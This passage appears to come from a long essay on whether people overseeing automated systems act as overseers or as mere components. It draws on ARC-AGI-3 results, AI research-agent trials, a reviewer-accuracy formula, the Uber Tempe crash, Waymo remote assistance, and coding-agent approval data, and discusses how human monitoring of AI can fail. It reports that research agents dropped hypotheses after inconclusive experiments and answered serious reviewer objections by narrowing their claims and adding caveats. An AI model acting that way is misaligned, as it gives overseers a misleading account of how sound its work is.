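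Astra also scored 99.9% with different software, which preserved both the notes it chose to keep and its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's standard software preserved only the notes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, although the two models had used different software. The 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress.

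But the higher score matters for the list of human advantages, because memory was on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI turned on settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense its history. If an employer keeps someone in a job because she remembers what happened an hour ago and the software does not, a change of settings could remove that reason.

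The gains may not carry over to less familiar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

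The games also leave out much of Bloomfield and Rushby's list, since players don't have to smell a leak or feel a pump vibrating. A chemical plant operator who notices that a pump sounds wrong still has an advantage over software that reads only the pump's pressure.

### Research agents and the people who judged their work

Games have definite rules for winning, so they are a poor test of the judgment that people need when nobody has defined success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents'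 papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. They gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after experiments too small to settle anything, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One author, Viet Nguyen, objected that his agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signals existed.

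Each agent could send its drafts to another AI agent that acted as a referee, which never recommended acceptance. The referee found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. When serious objections meant they needed to start again, the agents instead narrowed their claims and added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues never tried the AI referees on a good paper, so they cannot say whether the referees recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

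Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet tested Opus 5. On this evidence, people still had better judgment about open-ended research in mid-2026, though newer models might do better.

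The graders could judge the agents' papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. If agents did all such research, fewer people would have that experience. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. The graders could reject the papers only because Kirgis and colleagues had asked them to grade. If Kirgis and colleagues had instead asked them to supply the agents with better hypotheses, the same expertise would have gone into the papers, but the graders would have had no say over the result.

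### Being needed and being in charge

The second premise has a logical gap. If a process needs an ability that the machine lacks, it needs a person who has that ability. This dependence makes her a component in the causal sense, but it doesn't follow that she is allowed to correct or stop the machine. The need for her ability is therefore at least as good a reason to call her a component as to call her an overseer.

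People who label data for AI developers have an ability that AI lacks, but they aren't in charge. A language model trained only on text from the web is as likely to produce false or offensive answers as good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how developers correct this by training the model on human reviewers' feedback about its answers. The reviewers can tell an acceptable answer from a harmful one, which the model can't, and their choices affect everything the model later writes. But a reviewer who thinks the model is too dangerous to release can usually only give its answers low ratings. The developer chooses which answers reviewers see and decides when to release the model.

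The developer depends on human judgment but may not need any particular rater. If three people rate each answer and the majority decides, one person's rating doesn't affect the result when the other two agree.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a later method in which developers give the model a written list of principles and a second AI system, instead of human labellers, provides the feedback. To the extent that this works, developers no longer depend on people for that task. Replacing the labellers takes no authority away from them, because as labellers they had none over the model's release.

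Staff who handle exceptions have more power. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) discusses New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for injuries regardless of fault and handles about two million claims a year. The corporation planned to use software that could accept claims but not decline them. The software would immediately accept simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and pass the others to staff.

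These employees decide the difficult claims, but they have no authority over the software. They also don't review the claims it accepts, so in that role they would not notice if it began to accept false ones. A manager could accurately describe them as being in charge of the hard decisions, and an engineer could accurately describe them as the part of the process that handles whatever the software cannot.

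A defender of the premise could point out that being needed can give people power, but how much depends on how scarce their ability is and what the company allows. Workers whom a company cannot replace can refuse to work, and a company that relies on someone's judgment will often let her use it freely. Many surgeons and pilots have this kind of power. By contrast, almost anyone can tell a bicycle from a bus in a photograph, so a developer can depend heavily on human eyesight without giving any particular person much power.

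People can also have authority over a machine without being better than it at anything. A regulator can ground an airliner that none of its officials could fly. The officials need the legal power to ground it and enough information to know when to use that power.

### When review improves a yes-or-no decision

For oversight, the useful ability is telling a machine's wrong answers from its right ones. In a yes-or-no decision it is possible to calculate how good at this a reviewer has to be. Suppose a machine gives an answer, and the reviewer either lets it stand or reverses it. The result depends on three numbers:

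- *a* is the machine's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.
- *d* is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the reviewer overrides.
- *f* is the share of the machine's right answers that she overrides.

The first of her two shares, *d*, is 1 minus her miss rate. The second, *f*, measures how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, and she corrects a share *d* of them. Right answers make up *a*, and she spoils a share *f* of them. The change in accuracy is therefore:

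gain = (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*

A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones has a *d* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.05. The table shows what happens when she reviews 10,000 answers from machines of different accuracy.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
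| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

She raises the weakest machine's accuracy by 6 percentage points and lowers the best machine's by about 4.5 points, although her skill is the same in every row. This happens because the better machine leaves her fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

Review stops helping when the machine's accuracy reaches *d*/(*d* + *f*), where the gain is zero. For this reviewer, that is about 91%. Equivalently, review helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for her review to help. Even if she caught every error, she would lower the accuracy by reversing more than about 1% of the right answers.

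If an overseer always replaces the machine's answer with her own, the final accuracy is her own, so she helps only if she is better than the machine at the whole task. To improve on a machine that is better than she is, she has to override it where she has good reason to think it is wrong and defer to it elsewhere. A person can therefore usefully oversee a machine that outperforms her. But even with an ability the machine lacks, she can make its results worse if she does not know when to rely on that ability.

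A reviewer who approves everything has a gain of zero, because she neither corrects nor introduces errors. If the machine is 99% accurate, rubber-stamping produces better results than the conscientious reviewer in the table does. But rubber-stamping can still do harm, because other people may take fewer precautions if they believe someone is checking.

*d* and *f* would probably change with the machine, since someone who comes to trust it may override fewer of its right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones. A company therefore has to measure both. The usual test, planting errors for the reviewer to find, measures how many she misses but not how many right answers she overrides.

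### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let *C* be the cost of a machine error that goes uncorrected and *c* the cost of an error that the reviewer introduces. The average benefit of review per case is then:

benefit = (1 − *a*)*dC* − *afc*

Review is worthwhile when *C*/*c* is greater than *af*/((1 − *a*)*d*). For the 99% accurate machine and the same reviewer, that threshold is 9.9. Review lowers the accuracy, but it is still worthwhile if one of the machine's errors does more than about ten times as much harm as one of the reviewer's.

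Medical screening could easily meet this condition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software marks 10,000 scans as clear and 100 of those patients have cancer. A doctor who rereads the scans finds 50 of the cancers and calls back 495 healthy people for further tests. She has added about ten errors for every one she corrected, but many patients would think finding one cancer justifies ten unnecessary tests. The hospital also has to account for the time she spent reading 10,000 scans.

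A large difference in the cost of errors can also be a reason to keep people from intervening. An automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant may sometimes stop the process unnecessarily and waste a batch. An operator who can override the system could mistakenly cancel a necessary shutdown and let a vessel rupture. If a rupture costs 100 times as much as a lost batch, the same reviewer does harm even when the system is right only 80% of the time.

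A company can also have her review only the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a machine is 99% accurate over 10,000 cases and can identify 400 in which it is right only 80% of the time. If she reviews those 400, she corrects 40 answers and changes 16 right answers to wrong ones, so overall accuracy rises from 99% to 99.24%. If she reviews everything, it falls to 94.55%. The weakness is that she sees only the cases the machine selects, so she cannot catch the 20 errors it makes in the rest.

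### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set provided 370 separate comparisons.

They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. This allows comparison between experiments that measured performance in different ways. A positive value means the combination did better.

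| What they compared | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |

People generally did better with AI than without it. But on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This is what one would expect if people often overrode the AI's right answers or accepted its wrong ones.

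Two experiments with the same design show that whether people improve on an AI's accuracy depends on how well they do the task themselves. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone.

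Because the machine's accuracy was the same in both tasks, the difference must come from how people used its answers. If the AI was also right 73% of the time when it advised them, the formula implies that with the hotel reviews people changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and with the birds they corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers. (Where there are more than two possible answers, *d* counts only the wrong answers that the person puts right.) Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine, which fits both results.

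This gives the second premise some support, since people's involvement improved the result where they were better than the AI. But in more than 95% of the AI systems studied, the experimenters had people make the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whether or not they were better than the AI. In these experiments, people's ability therefore had little to do with whether they had authority, though it affected how well they used it.

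The results also differed widely between tasks. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options (−0.27), and somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). There were few creation tasks, and the gain on them was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

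Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore looked at generative AI, which produces text or images. They built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and extracts the results with little human help. The system covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35).

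The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap considerably, so the larger loss is not good evidence that combinations are getting worse. That loss is also based on only 171 comparisons, because most of the new experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents could have missed studies or misread them. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI system checked a larger sample.

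Neither analysis shows whether a particular hospital or bank should have people review its software. Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers with no special training. Many experiments in the earlier analysis also measured performance only by overall accuracy. As Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024, rare errors in radiology or bail decisions can be so harmful that it makes sense to involve people who prevent some of them, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

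### Dividing the work instead of checking it

If people add little by checking a machine that outperforms them, a company could give them different work. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this after examining what they call the control problem, people's tendency to become complacent or too deferential when a machine is reliable. In their view, the worst machine to supervise is one that works well enough for people to stop watching but still makes serious mistakes.

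They conclude that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at making them. When an algorithm is reliable enough, human complacency matters little because there are so few errors to catch. Nobody supervises a car's automatic transmission, for example. When an algorithm is much less reliable than that, people know it makes mistakes and stay alert.

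The special circumstances include cases where a weaker tool can use information in ways people cannot. A program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend may find patterns in far more records than a judge could read. Zerilli and colleagues accept that such a program might be useful, but the judge then has to consider the same question herself. They also warn that complacency could gradually return as the program improves.

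Their preferred solution is to split a decision into smaller tasks and give each one to the person or machine that does it better. At a border, for instance, a machine can check passports while officers search for drugs. The same standard applies to each task, so the machine should take over passport checks only if it does them significantly better than an officer. People then leave the machine's tasks alone and concentrate on their own.

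The evidence for dividing work in this way is encouraging but limited. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate tasks to people and AI in advance, and the average gain (0.22) could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) goes beyond this evidence in concluding that people have repeatedly made results worse on decisions where AI is stronger "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". It is reasonable to hope that deliberate design helps, but few of the experiments the paper relies on tested it.

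A rule that requires machines to be better than people also has to specify what "better" means, since a machine that makes fewer errors overall could still make more of the disastrous ones. New Zealand's accident insurer dealt with this by limiting the kinds of mistake its software could make. The software can accept claims, and the insurer loses some money if it accepts one wrongly. Only staff can refuse a claim, because a wrongful refusal could leave an injured person without help.

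Dividing the work makes good use of human abilities, but it does not preserve human oversight. Zerilli and colleagues want people effectively barred from interfering with the machine's part of the decision, and think that in many cases people don't even need to know its output. The officer who searches for drugs is a component of the border check because she can do something the passport machine cannot, but she has no say over whom the machine lets through.

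Somebody still has to decide which tasks go to people and which to machines, and to reconsider that decision as machines improve. People may do a task far better than a machine in March, but the machine may do it nearly as well by September, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games. A person who compares how well people and the machine perform, and can take a task away from the machine, is overseeing it even if she can't do any of the tasks herself.

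## How the human role has moved in driving and in software development

Machines have taken over driving and programming in stages, and people still work at each one. Some drivers steer for themselves, some watch the car steer, and some people work remotely, answering questions that driverless cars send them. Some programmers write every line of their code, while others give an AI agent a goal and check what it produces. If automation turns people into components, people at later stages should look more like components than those at earlier ones.

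### Six roles around an automated vehicle

Engineers usually classify automated cars by levels that SAE International, a standards body, has defined. At Level 2, the car steers and responds to slowing traffic, but the driver has to watch constantly. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within certain limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

The levels divide the driving between the car and a driver, so they leave out most of the other people a driverless car depends on. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, instead describes six roles in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*.

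| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | A driver who steers |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes when needed, even if the vehicle does not ask for help | A driver whose car keeps itself in its lane |
| Decider | Answers when the automation asks for a decision or an approval | An assistant who tells a driverless taxi what colour a traffic light is |
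| Responder | Handles an incident that the automation cannot | Someone who deals with the police after a crash |
| Standby | Waits, ready to take on one of the other roles | Staff in a remote operations centre |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | A mechanic at the depot |

People can do each job on site or remotely, and one person can have several jobs. Koopman distinguishes the supervisor from the decider by who has to notice the problem. A supervisor has to notice it herself, while a decider can wait until the vehicle requests help and so depends on the software to detect that it needs help.

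Under the causal test, an operator is in the loop and a supervisor is on the loop. A decider is a gate if the vehicle waits for her answer. If the vehicle goes ahead without one, she is at most a weak switch, because she can intervene only in what she has been shown.

### From steering to watching

The driver of a car without automation is a component in the causal sense, since the car goes nowhere unless someone drives it. She also has full authority over where it goes and when it stops. Driving is therefore a weak example for the argument that automation makes people into components, because the driver was one before any automation arrived.

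A Level 2 system changes the driver from an operator into a supervisor. The car keeps itself in its lane, and the driver's job is to notice when it is about to make a mistake. This is nominally the promotion that Liu and Xu describe, but many drivers do the new job poorly. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) recounts that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are paying attention and alerting those who are not.

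A driver who buys such a car at least chose it for her own convenience, while a company that tests self-driving software hires people to supervise it and has strong reasons to make sure they can.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving software in modified Volvo SUVs in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on an 11.2-mile loop. The person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet.

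On the night of 18 March, a car that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and Vasquez did |
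|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | The car kept its speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | It was too late to steer around her, and the software held back from braking for one second |
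| About 1 | A bicycle | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | An alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | A bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to anyone away from a crosswalk. For most of those seconds, it therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

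#### What the software left to the operator

Uber defined an emergency mainly as a situation in which the car would have to brake harder than 0.71 g to avoid a crash, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so in an emergency the software did not brake for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the second had started.

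After the second had passed, the software would brake at up to 0.71 g if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

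Vasquez was on the loop for ordinary driving, because the car kept going without her and she could override it at any moment. But she was a gate for hard braking during the one-second pause and for hard braking to soften a crash that the software could no longer prevent, because in both cases it would happen only if she did it. Uber had given her the job of overseeing the car and also relied on her to brake in these emergencies.

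That fits the first premise well. Uber's engineers had not worked out how to make the system tell real emergencies from false ones, so they left that task to the operator, much as Bainbridge had described in process plants. But Vasquez, the operator, was also a real overseer in one respect, because she could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still avoid it.

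#### Why she was not watching

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from her phone show that it was streaming a television show the whole time.

The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a person who has watched a car handle the same loop again and again might come to think that she doesn't need to supervise it.

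About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it test more cars. The second person had recorded events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or kept her attentive.

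Uber also had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some videos from the cameras inside its cars and identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Although the company depended on its operators' attention and had cameras that could check it, supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone reported a problem. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's videos.

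#### The outcome

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the car. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer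 blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone and said a crash had been only a matter of time.

The prosecutor described an overseer who neglected her duty, and the defence described a weak part that the company had built into its system. Both descriptions fit the evidence. Scholars use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system she only partly controls fails.

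Uber removed the one-second pause from its software, let it brake hard to make a crash less severe, and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. It also put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time, so safety in that case would no longer have depended on whether anyone was watching.

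### Answering a driverless car's questions

A company that takes the human driver out of the car still needs people elsewhere. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about this work comes from an investigation by Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. One reply, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes driverless trucks that act on an assistant's suggestion only if the software can find a safe way to do so. Waymo described a similar arrangement in its own letter, which Markey's office published in the same file as Interiano's. It works like this:

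1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request to a pool of agents.
2. It keeps driving, or waits, while its software continues to work on the problem. Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.
3. If the question is still open, an agent with the right training looks at it and answers, usually within seconds.
4. The software decides whether to use the answer.
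5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any other car.

The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says its agents do not watch the cars between requests and cannot steer them. A US team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo says it had never used outside training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

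In Koopman's terms, most of these agents are deciders. They fit none of the definitions of an overseer, because they do not monitor a car and will not notice a mistake unless its software sends them a query about it. According to Waymo, the software supervises the agents instead, checking their suggestions and rejecting any that seem unsafe. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues similarly recommended that machines monitor people.

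#### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop and wait. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan a request to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this as a preliminary finding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus.

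Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems justified. The software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject a human's answer when it requested help because it was uncertain about the scene. The check is therefore likely to be weakest when human help is most needed.

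The office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. The office is also concerned about connection delay, which Waymo says is typically 150 milliseconds one way for US centres and 250 for those abroad. The difference could matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but it matters less to someone who takes several seconds to look at a picture and answer a question about it.

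#### Assistant or driver

The companies hold that remote assistants do not drive and have no safety-critical function. They rely on a 2023 best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Waymo says an outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that it follows the document. The audit is evidence that Waymo's agents do what Waymo says they do, but it cannot show whether the industry's definition of remote assistance is a good one.

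Koopman rejects the definition, arguing that telling whether a light is red is part of driving. If the agent's answer can change what the car does, she shares responsibility for the result; otherwise, there was no point in asking her. In the model of Chiodo and colleagues, the question about the school bus was a real query, because one answer kept the car stopped and the other sent it past the children.

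Koopman thinks that choosing between "driver" and "assistant" hides the other roles people play, and he does not conclude that the remote assistant is simply a driver. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in another incident, for instance, the NTSB found that a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. For those minutes she was a responder with an open-ended problem to solve. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman asks whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

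None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars receive human help. Waymo said that the number of requests was not material because its software resolves most of them. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo could have reported the number that human agents answer. Markey has since called for federal oversight of this work (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

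### How many cars an assistant can serve

The rate of requests also determines how many assistants a company needs. The average number of assistants busy at once is the number of cars times the requests each car sends per hour times the hours each answer takes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car sends one question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. The 500 questions an hour take 500 minutes to answer, which keeps about 8 assistants busy. If something makes every car send a question every ten minutes instead, the 6,000 questions an hour keep 100 assistants busy.

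| How often each car asks | Questions per hour from 1,000 cars | Assistants busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 500 | 8 |
| Every hour | 1,000 | 17 |
| Every ten minutes | 6,000 | 100 |

A company that normally needs 8 assistants might have 12 on duty to cover busy moments. If its cars start to need an answer after every ten minutes of driving, and stand still until they get one, the 12 assistants can release only 12 cars a minute. Each car drives for ten minutes before stopping again, so only about 120 are moving at any time and nearly 870 are waiting. Most of the fleet is blocking the road, even though the assistants and the software in each car are working as fast as before.

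The same arithmetic shows that Waymo's staffing figures are weak evidence of how often its agents help each car. If all 70 agents did nothing but answer questions, they could answer 1.4 an hour for each of the 3,000 cars at one minute per answer, or 5.6 at 15 seconds per answer. The true rate could be far below either figure, since the agents also have other work and must spend some of their time waiting.

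#### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

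One power cut caused thousands of requests for help, just as one technician's faulty equipment can miscalibrate two gauges. A company that sets its staffing as though each car's need for help is independent of the others' will have too few people when all the cars need help for the same reason.

Waymo told Markey two months later that its software sometimes requests help even when it could confidently proceed. During the outage, however, some cars held up traffic while they waited for an agent to answer, which suggests that they depended on her response to proceed, whatever the company called her role.

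Waymo instructed its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. It also planned a software update to help them cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). If the update leads the cars to request human confirmation less often, it will reduce delays but also give people fewer chances to refuse.

Aurora has a different safeguard. If nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. By this design, the truck needs the assistant to complete its journey but not to stop safely. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) calls such a stop a state of minimum risk, and argues that people still have control because they decide beforehand whether the vehicle is safe enough to use. But that control belongs to the engineers and regulators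 who approve the vehicle, not to the assistant.

### From writing code to approving it

A programmer without an AI agent is in much the same position as an ordinary driver. She writes all the code and decides what it should do. Earlier tools that completed a line or suggested a function didn't change this, because she accepted or rejected each suggestion as she typed.

With a coding agent, the programmer describes what she wants, and the agent reads the existing files, edits them, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. She no longer writes the code, but in the agent's most cautious setting she must approve each edit or command before it proceeds.

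Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of the tool's permission prompts. The approval rate alone does not show whether they are reviewing the prompts or rubber-stamping them. If 95% of the steps an agent proposes are harmless and useful, a programmer who judged every step perfectly would approve 95% of all steps, while one who clicked without reading might approve 93%. Telling the two apart requires knowing what share of the harmful or useless steps each one approved.

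Approval fatigue is still likely, because a programmer might see dozens of prompts in an hour, nearly all for routine actions, and each one interrupts her other work.

### Watching and interrupting

Programmers can also let the agent act without asking and step in when they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

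Interruptions rose along with automatic approval, which suggests that many experienced users were still paying attention but had moved from approving each action to stopping the agent when necessary. A programmer who no longer answers prompts may have more time to watch what the agent is doing.

Part of the rise in interruptions may reflect only a change of method, because a person who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. An interruption about every 11 turns shows that someone was present, but not how many mistakes they missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that its customers can safely give its product more freedom.

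Even so, this is a better outcome than the one in Tempe, and differences between the two jobs could explain it. An agent makes mistakes often enough to keep its user alert, whereas Vasquez sat through one uneventful loop after another. The programmer also wants the result for her own purposes. If she looks away for a minute, she can usually undo what the agent did, while a safety driver who looks away for five seconds may be too late to prevent a crash.

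### Judging the result by tests

Watching agents write code stops being practical when they write it faster than a person can read it. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the Bun program for running JavaScript, described a port (a move of existing software to a new language or platform) of 535,496 lines in 11 days with one supervising engineer.

At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks of 40 hours. An engineer who did nothing but read for eight hours on each of the 11 days would cover about 35,000 lines, less than 7% of the total. Reading around the clock would cover about 20%. The engineer must therefore have relied on something other than reading for most of the code, most likely automated tests, which run a program and check that it behaves as it should.

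A port suits this method unusually well because the old version already shows what the new one should do, and the tests people wrote for the old version are independent of the agents that produced the new one. An entirely new program has no such reference, so someone has to decide how it should behave and write tests for that. If the agents also write the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

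An engineer who chooses the tests in advance, and can refuse to release code that fails them, oversees the work in the anticipatory mode that Baum and Laux describe. Her authority extends only to faults that somebody thought to test for.

### Directing AI research

AI laboratories have begun using their own systems in the same way for research, and in 2026 some of them published figures on how much of the direction still comes from people. The figures are all self-reported, and outsiders have not checked them.

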